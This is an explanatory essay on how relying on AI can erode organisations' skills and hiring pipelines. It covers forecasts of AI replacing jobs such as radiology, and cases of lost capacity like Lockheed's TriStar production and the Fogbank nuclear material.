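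Remote work is another possible explanation, since beginners learn less from colleagues they rarely meet. The economists Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring was much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find this in the payroll data. They think the results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements.

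The payroll sample also differs from the country as a whole. From 2022 to 2024, it showed a gap of about 13 percentage points in employment growth between young workers in the most and least exposed jobs. A national Census Bureau survey showed a gap of two points, which could be chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, but in education, health and public administration the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the exposed jobs. The decline looks real in private offices, with little sign of it in the public sector.

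Payroll records don't include employers' reasons, so they can't show whether AI was already doing the beginners' work or employers only expected it to. But some executives said they were hiring less in anticipation of AI, which suggests that expectations explain at least some of the decline.

A fall in hiring matters most in jobs that take years to learn. Suppose a tax office has 100 expert auditors and five leave each year. Training takes eight years, and half of the beginners leave before they finish. The office needs to hire

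5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 beginners a year

to keep its number of experts steady. If it hires only five a year for three years, it will later be short of

3 × 5 × 0.5 = 7.5 experts

but it won't notice for eight years. In the meantime its accounts will look better, because it pays fewer trainees and its experts spend less time teaching them.

Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that this delay makes the mistake easy to repeat, since nobody can trace a missing expert to one hiring freeze. Rohde compares the problem to US agencies' old computer systems, some of which are critical and still run in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. A shortage of people who know COBOL has made these systems riskier and more expensive to replace.

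The COBOL comparison also gives an employer some reason for optimism, because AI can explain old code to a programmer who never learned the language. If AI can do most of an auditor's work in eight years, the tax office won't need the missing seven or eight experts, and training people for jobs that were about to disappear would have been unfair to them. AI may also help beginners do useful work sooner, as it did for the less experienced doctors in Norway while they had it.

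The office has to decide now how many beginners to hire, though, and if the forecast is wrong, it can't hire many trained tax auditors elsewhere. Private companies may between them train too few people even if every manager foresees the shortage, because each would rather hire people whose training its competitors paid for.

### An accounting firm without its software

An employer may not notice that its staff have lost a skill until it stops using the software that did the work. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and co-authors studied an accounting firm where software had for years handled the accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines that a business owns. When the firm stopped using the software, it found that its accountants could no longer do this work properly.

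In fixed-asset accounting, if a business buys a machine for €50,000 and expects it to last ten years, the accountant lowers its recorded value by €5,000 a year. After four years the recorded value is €30,000, so selling the machine for €34,000 produces a gain of €4,000. Software can calculate these figures once the accountant enters the purchase and the sale. An accountant who has only entered transactions for years may not remember how to account for a sale, or notice when the software makes a mistake.

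Rinta-Kahila and co-authors explain the loss as a vicious circle. The accountants came to trust the software, so they paid less attention to what it did, did less to keep up their knowledge and checked its results less carefully. As they understood less of the work, they depended more on the software. Neither they nor their managers had much reason to notice, because the firm was still producing accounts.

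The accountants recovered by relearning the work while they were already responsible for it. This was easier because textbooks explain how to account for fixed assets. A tax auditor's tacit knowledge isn't in any textbook, so it would take longer to recover.

This case involves a single firm using conventional automation, so it shows that such a loss can happen but not how common it is. Rohde argues more broadly that when managers see convincing AI output, they conclude that they have replaced the ability behind it. They then hire fewer people and depend more on the AI supplier, while the organisation loses the people who could check the output, repair it or teach others to do so.

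Rohde offers no new data, and some of the paper's evidence is old for such a fast-moving technology. Rohde cites a trial from early 2025 in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI while believing it had sped them up. AI coding tools have improved greatly since then. Better tools make the loss of skill harder to notice, because the output gives managers even less reason to worry. They also make the loss less harmful, because people need to step in less often.

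### When a skill can safely lapse

Losing skills to machines has usually done little harm. Few accountants can still add up a long column of figures in their heads, but this doesn't matter because calculators almost never make mistakes and a broken one is easy to replace. A skill can safely lapse if the machine is reliable in the conditions where people will use it and nobody will have to take over from it. If someone might have to take over, whether the skill can safely lapse depends on how much time they would have to relearn it, which could be a week for an accounting firm but may be only minutes for a pilot.

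A system that is reliable in normal conditions can still fail in unusual ones. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars once satellite navigation worked well, and brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy could disable the satellites. Similarly, a benefits office whose AI is normally reliable may need its staff's skills during a cyberattack or after parliament changes the rules overnight.

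The Norwegian results suggest that it is too early to let doctors' colonoscopy skills decline, because AI did not help experienced doctors find more polyps. The doctors still relied mostly on their own eyes, and they also have to steer the instrument to bring growths into view before the AI can detect them. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, summed up an argument for accepting the loss of skill as "who cares if more cancer is identified", but replied that a biased AI without supervision could make its mistakes on a massive scale.

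A second AI system could sometimes take over instead of a person. This would work well when the first system is down, but less well when the first has applied a rule incorrectly, since the second might make the same mistake.

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a way for employers to decide which jobs to protect. The three work at the AI research lab of the bank Santander. Part of their method scores the risk of losing tacit knowledge:

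risk = 0.4 × (1 − *κ*) + 0.3 × *IR* + 0.3 × *CM*

Here *κ* is how fully the work can be written down, *IR* is how hard the loss would be to reverse, and *CM* is how critical the work is. Each runs from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.7 or more means that the employer should keep the job. Reasonable guesses for fixed-asset accounting might be 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5, which give

0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.28

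For the auditor who can judge a restaurant's takings, guesses of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6 give

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74

The method would therefore let the accountants' skill lapse and protect the auditor's, which seems right. But the result depends heavily on the guesses and on weights that the lab's own experts chose. In one of their examples, a senior job that needs a lot of expert judgement scores only about 0.56, so the employer could automate it unless another part of the method prevented that.

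Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also recognise that many small decisions to automate can add up. Their method warns when AI does at least 80% of a process, measured by the time its tasks take, but cancels the warning if a regulator requires a person to take part in at least one step. That exception is hard to justify if the person has lost the skill. An official who approves 200 AI decisions a day and hasn't decided a case alone for five years may satisfy the law without being able to recognise a wrong decision. The office could have the official decide a few cases each week before seeing the AI's answer, which would keep the skill in use and show whether it was declining.

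## How reliable forecasts of AI replacing a job have been

A tax office can safely train fewer auditors only if AI can do the work by the time the auditors it didn't train would have been ready. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability have been badly wrong, some too early and others too late. Ten years after a leading AI researcher advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, radiologists are still in short supply. In mathematics, AI reached major milestones years before most forecasters expected.

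### The forecast about radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a conference that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, but allowed that it might take ten.

AI did improve quickly at reading images. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University released CheXNet, a program that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia. On a test of 420 images, it scored slightly higher than the average of four radiologists. By 2025 the US regulator had cleared more than 700 AI tools for radiology. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes tools that detect abnormalities, measure tumours, prioritise urgent scans and suggest diagnoses.

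Some of the best evidence that such tools save work comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each scan. In the trial, AI sorted the scans by risk, and a single radiologist read most of them. Radiologists working with AI found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings than those working without it, but a radiologist still looked at every scan.

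Demand for radiologists grew anyway. Their average pay in the United States reached $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Deena Mousa, writing in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025, gave a lower average of $520,000 but put the rise since 2015 at 48%. Consumer prices rose by about 36% over those years, so pay after inflation grew by

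1.48 ÷ 1.36 − 1 ≈ 9%

which is a modest gain, but in a job that Hinton expected to disappear.

Dans (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists* that demand for radiologists has grown 26% since the forecast and that nearly all of them use AI every day. The share who use AI daily may be lower, since only about half of the European radiologists who answered a 2024 survey used AI at all. In November 2026, Siddiqui's *Addressing Radiology's Workforce Crisis* still described a shortage of radiologists and a growing number of scans. Siddiqui heads a company that helps build AI for medical imaging, so he has an interest in presenting AI as the remedy.

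Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is also short of 600 imaging technicians, who position patients and operate the scanners. Their shortage is weak evidence about Hinton's forecast because his advice didn't concern them, but it shows that reading the image is only one part of producing a diagnosis.

If American hospitals had followed the advice and stopped training radiologists for five years from 2016, they would have ended up about 5,000 short, since they train roughly 1,000 a year. Training takes at least five years after medical school, so the first radiologists trained after the stop would only now be starting work. The forecast did put off some students. In a survey of Canadian medical students published in 2019, about a sixth of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said that anxiety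 about AI had changed their minds.

Bolt (2026) writes in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that Hinton has since admitted his prediction about jobs was wrong. In 2025 he told The New York Times that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

### Why AI that reads scans did not replace radiologists

Most of the tools do one narrow job. A program that detects pneumonia may not look for a broken rib or a misplaced feeding tube, but a radiologist who reads the same X-ray has to notice both.

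Some programs also do worse at a new hospital. John Zech and co-authors trained one to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two American institutions. When it compared new X-rays of a patient with pneumonia and a patient without, it gave the sick patient the higher score 93% of the time if the X-rays came from those institutions, but only 82% of the time if they came from a third. Pneumonia was far more common at one of the first two, and the program had apparently learned to use signs of where an X-ray came from to judge whether the patient had it.

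Liability is another obstacle. If AI reads a scan alone and misses a tumour, the patient might sue the hospital or the company that made the program, and neither can easily estimate what such cases would cost. Responsibility is clearer when a radiologist signs the report, but the hospital still has to pay the radiologist.

Radiologists also do much besides reading scans. They advise other doctors, perform procedures and teach. A study in Vancouver published in 2013 found that they spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI halved that time, it would save

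0.36 × 0.5 = 18%

of a radiologist's working week. As in a government office, more cases can cancel such a saving, and here a rise of 22% would be enough. Faster reading can itself add to the work, because doctors order more scans when they get the results sooner.

Newer AI models can look for many conditions at once, so they may overcome the limits of narrower tools. The past ten years therefore don't prove that radiologists' jobs are safe for the next ten. One economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez thought most jobs would be reasonably safe, but only as long as AI doesn't make a "quantum leap" to something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

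### Mathematics

In mathematics, by contrast, forecasters underestimated AI. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how AI would do a year later on a set of high school competition problems. The forecasters expected it to get about 13% right, and it got 50%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts said 8.6% and the superforecasters said 2.3%. AI reached the gold medal standard in July 2025.

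Progress then sped up. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry a prize of $1 million each, by proving that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Computers checked every step of both proofs.

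Not long before, informed people were still debating whether this was possible. Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt, covered whether AI could ever solve a Millennium Prize problem. In 2025 Litt had offered three-to-one odds that AI would not be able to write papers as good as the year's best by 2030, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. By early 2026 he expected to lose the bet. Even people who build AI seem to have been surprised. Noam Brown of OpenAI said in September that he never wanted to "underestimate the AI" again (Patel 2026, *Noam Brown*).

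Hinton was wrong about what AI would do to radiologists' jobs, although it matched them on some image-reading tests within the five years he forecast. The mathematics forecasters instead underestimated how well AI would do the task itself, but the results don't show that it can do a mathematician's whole job. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Both points can be true, but Ord's matters more to an employer who wants to replace a whole job.

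Two famous cases show that a good forecast about a task can be a poor forecast about the job that includes it. They can't show how often forecasts fail, because people remember these cases for how wrong the forecasts were.

### What forecasters expect now

The broadest recent survey is *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June. Between 20 April and 11 May, it asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

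The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, but both dates assume that it happens before 2100. The experts gave that an 80% chance. If it does happen, they put a 25% probability on 2039 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier. Multiplying these by 80% gives a rough overall probability:

by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%

by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%

by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

On these figures, the chance of AGI doesn't pass 50% until the late 2050s. But the institute's definition requires AI to succeed in every occupation, and an employer needs a forecast for only one. AI could take over most of a tax office's work decades before it meets that definition.

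The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results. One of its short-term forecasts was about how long a software task AI could complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. In April the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success, and the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had already reached 3.1 hours.

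In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR also revised a forecast she had made in January. She had predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person 24 hours, but by early March she expected that figure to exceed 100 hours. She warned that METR was running out of tasks long enough to measure the best models. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI's abilities were "getting harder to measure".

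Patel revised his longer-term forecast as well. In July 2025 he gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. On 13 November 2026 he wrote that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He reasons that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI already does well, because researchers can test whether a new method improves a model. He concludes that AI could soon do this research, and that each improvement would speed up the next.

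Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that last step. Better AI researchers would still have to work with roughly the same computing power and data, and Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that they could sustain rapid progress. He debated this with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects AI to advance much faster, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

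| Forecaster | Date | What they forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on the institute's panel | April–May 2026 | AI that meets the AGI definition above, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |
| Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
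| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | AI improves itself until it surpasses every human expert before 2029 | 10–20% |
| Kokotajlo | 27 November 2026 | The same | Over 50% |

Some of the spread comes from forecasters answering different questions. The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, also forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines this as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using it for coding. A company could reach that point and still employ all its programmers.

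Forecasters also revise their dates in both directions. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026). If training a tax auditor takes eight years, forecasts could reverse several times before a trainee finishes.

Some predictions have been accurate. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and it met that goal on time, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

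### From a good test result to a changed workplace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that electricity followed the same course. Factories took decades to benefit fully from it because they had to change their layout and reorganise work as well as replace the steam engine.

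Patel expects much faster AI progress than some others do, but even he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that current models are less useful because they lack basic learning abilities. A new employee who handles the same kind of case for six months gets better at it, whereas a model may need someone to explain the office's habits again each time.

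Most headlines about AI cover only whether it can do a task in a test. A manager needs to estimate when that will happen, when AI will do the task reliably in their own organisation, and when the law and the public will accept it.

A tool can do well in tests and poorly in the workplace. The software company Epic reported good results for its tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and supplied it to hundreds of American hospitals. In 2021 Andrew Wong and co-authors checked it on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and still raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Hospitals had accepted the tool before anyone had shown that it worked for their own patients.

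The same gap appears inside AI companies. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. That is impressive, but an employer usually needs far better than even odds. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths at 80% success. Estimates based on benchmarks, or standard tests, put the best AI at 26.7 hours in September 2026, which was 133 times the figure from OpenAI's own work:

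26.7 hours ÷ 133 ≈ 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes

Part of this gap comes from comparing the best model from any company with OpenAI's own models. When Naam compared matching models, he found a ratio of about 33. He also considers the objections that some of the company's tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI. Even so, a ratio of 33 is large enough that benchmark results alone are a poor basis for planning job cuts.

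The law can limit the use of an AI system even when it works. US rules require a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram, so a hospital can't leave that job to AI however accurate it becomes. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects, with exceptions such as when another law authorises them and protects the people affected. The public can also resist a system that works, and Kapoor and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which they say are already safer than human drivers.

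### Why checkable work gets there sooner

Work is checkable if someone can find out quickly and easily whether the result is right. Developers can train AI on such work by letting it attempt many problems and rewarding the answers that pass. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this method has driven the gains in mathematics and coding but is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between work that is checkable and work that is not.

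An unreliable system is also useful when its answers can be checked. In October 2026 OpenAI published solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. This was a great success for mathematics, where a failed attempt uses only computing time, but a benefits office could not operate if only 9% of its decisions were right.

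If each attempt has probability *p* of being right, the chance of at least one correct answer in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model has a 10% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, the chance that at least one of thirty independent attempts is correct is about 96%. In practice the chance is lower, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. A proof checker can pick out the correct answer from the thirty. Without a checker, an employee has to read all thirty, which may take longer than doing the work themselves.

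AI can fail at a task even when its work can be checked. Programmers can run their code to see whether it works, yet OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the process of running a trained model. A check may also cover only part of what matters. For example, it may show whether a program gives the right answer but not whether anyone can maintain it.

When an AI system's work can be checked quickly, an employer can find out early how reliable it is on the employer's own cases. AI weather models won trust quickly partly because forecasters could see within days whether each storm forecast was right. A tax office that has AI compare the wages on last year's returns with employers' records can count the AI's errors within a day. But if the office asks AI which struggling businesses should get more time to pay, it may wait years to see which of them survive, and it will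 never know whether those it refused would have paid in full with more time.

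## What it takes to rebuild lost capacity

An office that finds out late that its AI system decides cases badly may need the people who used to decide them. It can ask staff who left last month to come back, but if they left five years ago, it has to rebuild, which takes more than hiring the same number of people.

Much of the old staff's knowledge was tacit and left with them. The office also lost the team's shared routines. In debt collection, a clerk might know which lawyer can settle a disputed claim with one phone call, and the lawyer might know which clerks' summaries to trust. Equally able new employees still have to learn this.

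Teaching them takes up the time of the experts who remain. Suppose a tax office has 100 auditors and 60 leave. If each of the other 40 trains one beginner and spends a quarter of the week on it, the office loses the work of another

40 × 0.25 = 10 auditors

and it still has 20 beginners to find teachers for. The beginners will do some useful work, but the office may well get slower before it gets faster. Experts don't expect the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and Census Bureau to replace their lost expertise quickly either, as Heckman (2026) reported in *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin*.

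Some former employees won't come back. At the IRS, only a third of those invited back after taking deferred resignation returned. Some of the others had probably retired or found better jobs, but an employer that has just pushed people out also has to convince them that it won't do so again.

By the time an office tries to rebuild a team, the finance ministry may have spent the savings on something else, so the office has to compete for the money again. If parliament repealed the team's legal powers when it closed the team, it has to pass a new law to restore them. Keeping the law isn't enough without the money. The US Office of Technology Assessment has long been closed because Congress stopped funding it, even though the law that created it is still in force.

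### How fast an organisation forgets

Organisational forgetting is the loss of an organisation's experience over time. It can happen even if no individual forgets anything, because people leave and others take over their jobs. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), the economist Lanier Benkard measured it in the production of the Lockheed TriStar, a large passenger jet, using company records of how many hours of labour went into each plane. Lockheed built 250 TriStars between 1970 and 1984.

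At first the TriStar followed the usual pattern, in which workers get faster with practice. The 112th plane took 226,000 labor hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose despite the added practice, reaching a second peak with the 181st plane, which Lockheed completed in March 1980.

Demand for airliners was uneven in these years, and Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. Aircraft makers usually lay off workers when output falls, and often can't get the same people back when it recovers. A union agreement made this worse by requiring Lockheed to fill openings from within if possible. Each move left another job to fill, so a single vacancy could put as many as ten people into work they had to learn.

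Benkard described the company's experience with this equation:

*E*ₜ = *δ* × *E*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ₋₁

Here *E*ₜ is the experience the company has in month *t*, counted in planes. *E*ₜ₋₁ is its experience a month earlier, *q*ₜ₋₁ is the number of planes it built in that earlier month, and *δ* (delta) is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If *δ* is 1, the company forgets nothing. Benkard's estimate was 0.96, so the share that survives a year is

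0.96¹² ≈ 0.613

or about 61%. The labour needed for each plane depends on experience:

hours per plane = *A* × *E*^(−0.63)

where *A* is a constant. If Lockheed had built nothing for a year, the next plane would have taken

0.613^(−0.63) ≈ 1.36

times as many hours, an increase of 36%. After two years the increase would have been about 85%.

The equation also limits how much experience a company can accumulate. Lockheed built 1.65 planes a month on average. At that steady rate, its experience would stop growing once the 4% it forgot each month equalled the 1.65 planes it added:

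1.65 ÷ 0.04 ≈ 41 planes

A company that had built 200 planes would work as if it had built about 41. If it then halved its output for good, each plane would eventually need about 55% more labour.

Besides forgetting, a design change contributed to the rise. In 1978 Lockheed introduced a version with a shorter fuselage, and only about 70% of its experience carried over, so the first of these planes took about 25% more labour than the old version would have. Benkard also tested whether a strike in 1977, wages or the price of materials explained the rise, and none of them did. The equation closely matched the actual hours when it included forgetting and the new version.

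Benkard inferred the forgetting from output and had no records of who left, so the study can't separate the loss of staff from the fading of skills among those who stayed. The 4% is also not a reliable estimate for office work. Benkard doubted that forgetting matters in every industry, and noted that the three where researchers had found it (aircraft, shipbuilding and service franchises) all use a lot of labour and have high turnover. A TriStar worker could spend four weeks on one assembly, so some tasks came up only rarely. A clerk who handles thirty claims a day would probably relearn the work much faster, while a tax auditor who completes a few large cases a year is closer to the aircraft worker.

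### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name for a secret material in the W76, a nuclear warhead for submarine missiles. The factory that made it, at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, stopped work in the 1990s, and the government dismantled it. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons, started a programme to refurbish the warheads and needed to make Fogbank again. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experts had retired or left.

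NNSA knew making Fogbank again was one of the programme's biggest risks. It planned to build a new factory early enough to leave two years for practice, to experiment in a small pilot plant that had survived, and to study an alternative material that was easier to make. But the factory, the first built at Y-12 in 30 years, opened about a year late after a dispute over safety rules. The agency stopped funding the pilot plant in 2003 because other weapons had priority, and resumed only in 2004. It also dropped the alternative material, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In its review of an earlier warhead, the agency had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

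In March 2007 the agency found problems in its final batches of Fogbank. It completed the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went to fixing production and $23 million to developing the alternative after all. The other $24 million kept the warhead assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

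The trouble was partly that the new Fogbank was too pure. Engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the warhead needed an impurity that was present in the old material. They had to change the process to put it back, according to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on a 2009 article from Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory. If the original staff hadn't realised that the impurity mattered, even a careful interview before they retired might not have prevented this mistake.

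NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said that any new factory for such a complex material has difficulties, but conceded that the loss of experienced staff had added to them. It also said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. The Center read GAO's report as evidence of bad management rather than missing expertise.

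Both objections have some merit. GAO noted that the factory's one-year delay almost exactly matched the programme's. Nuclear factories can also take a very long time to build even when nobody has lost the old capacity. According to GAO (2025), NNSA began planning a new uranium plant at Y-12 in 2004 and expects it to be fully working in 2034, at a cost of $10.35 billion, while the building it will replace is still in use. The eight years between the decision to make Fogbank again and a certified process therefore include a lot of ordinary construction and poor planning. The impurity is better evidence of lost knowledge, because a factory that opened on time would have had the same problem.

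### Copying the atomic bomb

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented" if people stopped designing them and no new generation learned from the old one. Physics textbooks would survive, but building a bomb would again require years of trial and error.

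One piece of historical evidence is how long it took to copy the first atomic bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. The Soviet Union had some of Europe's best physicists, and Stalin gave the work top priority. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article, recounts that the Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, although several of its scientists had worked on the original project.

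Part of the Soviet delay came from having to produce plutonium in a country devastated by the war, so a lack of tacit knowledge doesn't explain all four years. Mackenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude bomb fairly quickly.

Weapons designers at two US laboratories insisted in interviews that their computer programs, some with up to a million lines of code, did not remove the need for human judgement. Those programs have improved since. When NNSA returned to the alternative to Fogbank in 2007, better computer models had made it more confident that the alternative would work. An organisation that loses a capacity may therefore find a new way to do the job by the time it needs that capacity again.

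### From weapons to offices

Most offices can rebuild more easily than a weapons factory. Fogbank is secret, so NNSA couldn't hire people from a competitor or look up the process in a textbook. A tax office can recruit private accountants, and tax law is public. It can also start with simple returns and add harder ones as its staff improve.

An office can also lose an essential step that nobody recorded. For example, the manual at a benefits office might tell staff to reject incomplete applications, but experienced clerks always phoned the applicant and asked for the missing document. They thought of this as ordinary politeness, so nobody wrote it down. New clerks who followed the manual exactly would reject thousands of people who qualify.

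The benefits office might also take longer than NNSA to notice a problem, because NNSA could test each batch against a specification. New clerks who process applications quickly and follow the manual would appear to be doing well, especially if the office had lost the evaluators who used to recheck decisions.

### What a failed AI system leaves behind

Switching off a bad AI system doesn't restore the office that existed before it. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses its title as a term for the lasting harm after an organisation withdraws such a system. This harm includes wrong classifications that stay in the records, work routines that still follow the system's categories, and staff who have lost the judgement to decide alone or no longer trust it. The public may also distrust the institution, and the people who were harmed may find that nobody accepts responsibility for them.

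The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the better documented of Frimpong's two cases. The tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but government reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Both the algorithm and officials' own conduct contributed to the harm.

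The other case is a recruitment tool that Amazon developed from 2014 and abandoned because it penalised women. Frimpong admits there is no direct evidence of how it affected Amazon's later hiring. The Dutch case doesn't show that staff lost their judgement either. The accountants who had to relearn fixed-asset accounting are better evidence for that part of the argument.

Frimpong recommends that an organisation preserve a record of the decisions a system influenced before shutting it down, then review those decisions, repair the harm and name someone responsible. This would also help with rebuilding, because if a benefits office doesn't know which of its old decisions came from a faulty system, its new staff will treat the errors as precedents.

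### Whether AI can speed up rebuilding

AI may make rebuilding lost capacity much faster. It can search old files, answer a newcomer's questions at any hour and explain software whose developers have left. If it works well enough, an employer could cut capacity early and repair a mistake at a modest cost.

Some of the research is still at an early stage. *Expert Mind* (2026) describes a system that would record energy experts' knowledge before they leave and let their successors query it, but the paper has only a design and a test plan, with no results yet. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), AI agents questioned simulated employees to reconstruct descriptions of company databases and recovered 94.9% of the information. Real employees sometimes forget things or are too busy to answer. The study also tested only the kind of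 knowledge that people can put into words when asked.

The best evidence on judgement comes from an experiment on mathematics tutoring. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 320 short tutoring conversations in which a child had made a mistake, each with a novice's reply and an expert's. They asked it to work out the steps the experts followed. They then gave these steps to people who had never tutored mathematics and asked them to reply to other children's mistakes. A second group got advice that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with four expert tutors.

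The novices scored 0.84 points below the experts on a ten-point scale without any advice, and 0.43 points below with the advice from the interviews. With the steps that GPT-4o had found in the conversations, they scored about the same as the experts. When GPT-4o wrote the steps without seeing the conversations, the gap was 0.48 points, so closing the rest of it depended on the experts' recorded behaviour.

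This result is impressive for an old model and suggests that AI can recover some knowledge that experts can't explain. But each novice wrote only five short replies, and GPT-4o also scored them, though other models gave consistent results. Most of the advantage over the interview advice came from replies that sounded more caring. The model's steps had tutors acknowledge the child's effort and end with encouragement, while the interview advice listed encouragement as one of ten options. The novices may have benefited partly from simpler instructions.

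A tax office with ten years of audit files could try the same method. AI might find that experienced auditors compared a restaurant's takings with the meat it bought, even if they never mentioned this when training new staff. The AI couldn't learn from what an auditor noticed on a visit and never wrote down. The office would also have to keep the files. GPT-4o would have had little to work with at NNSA, where few records existed.

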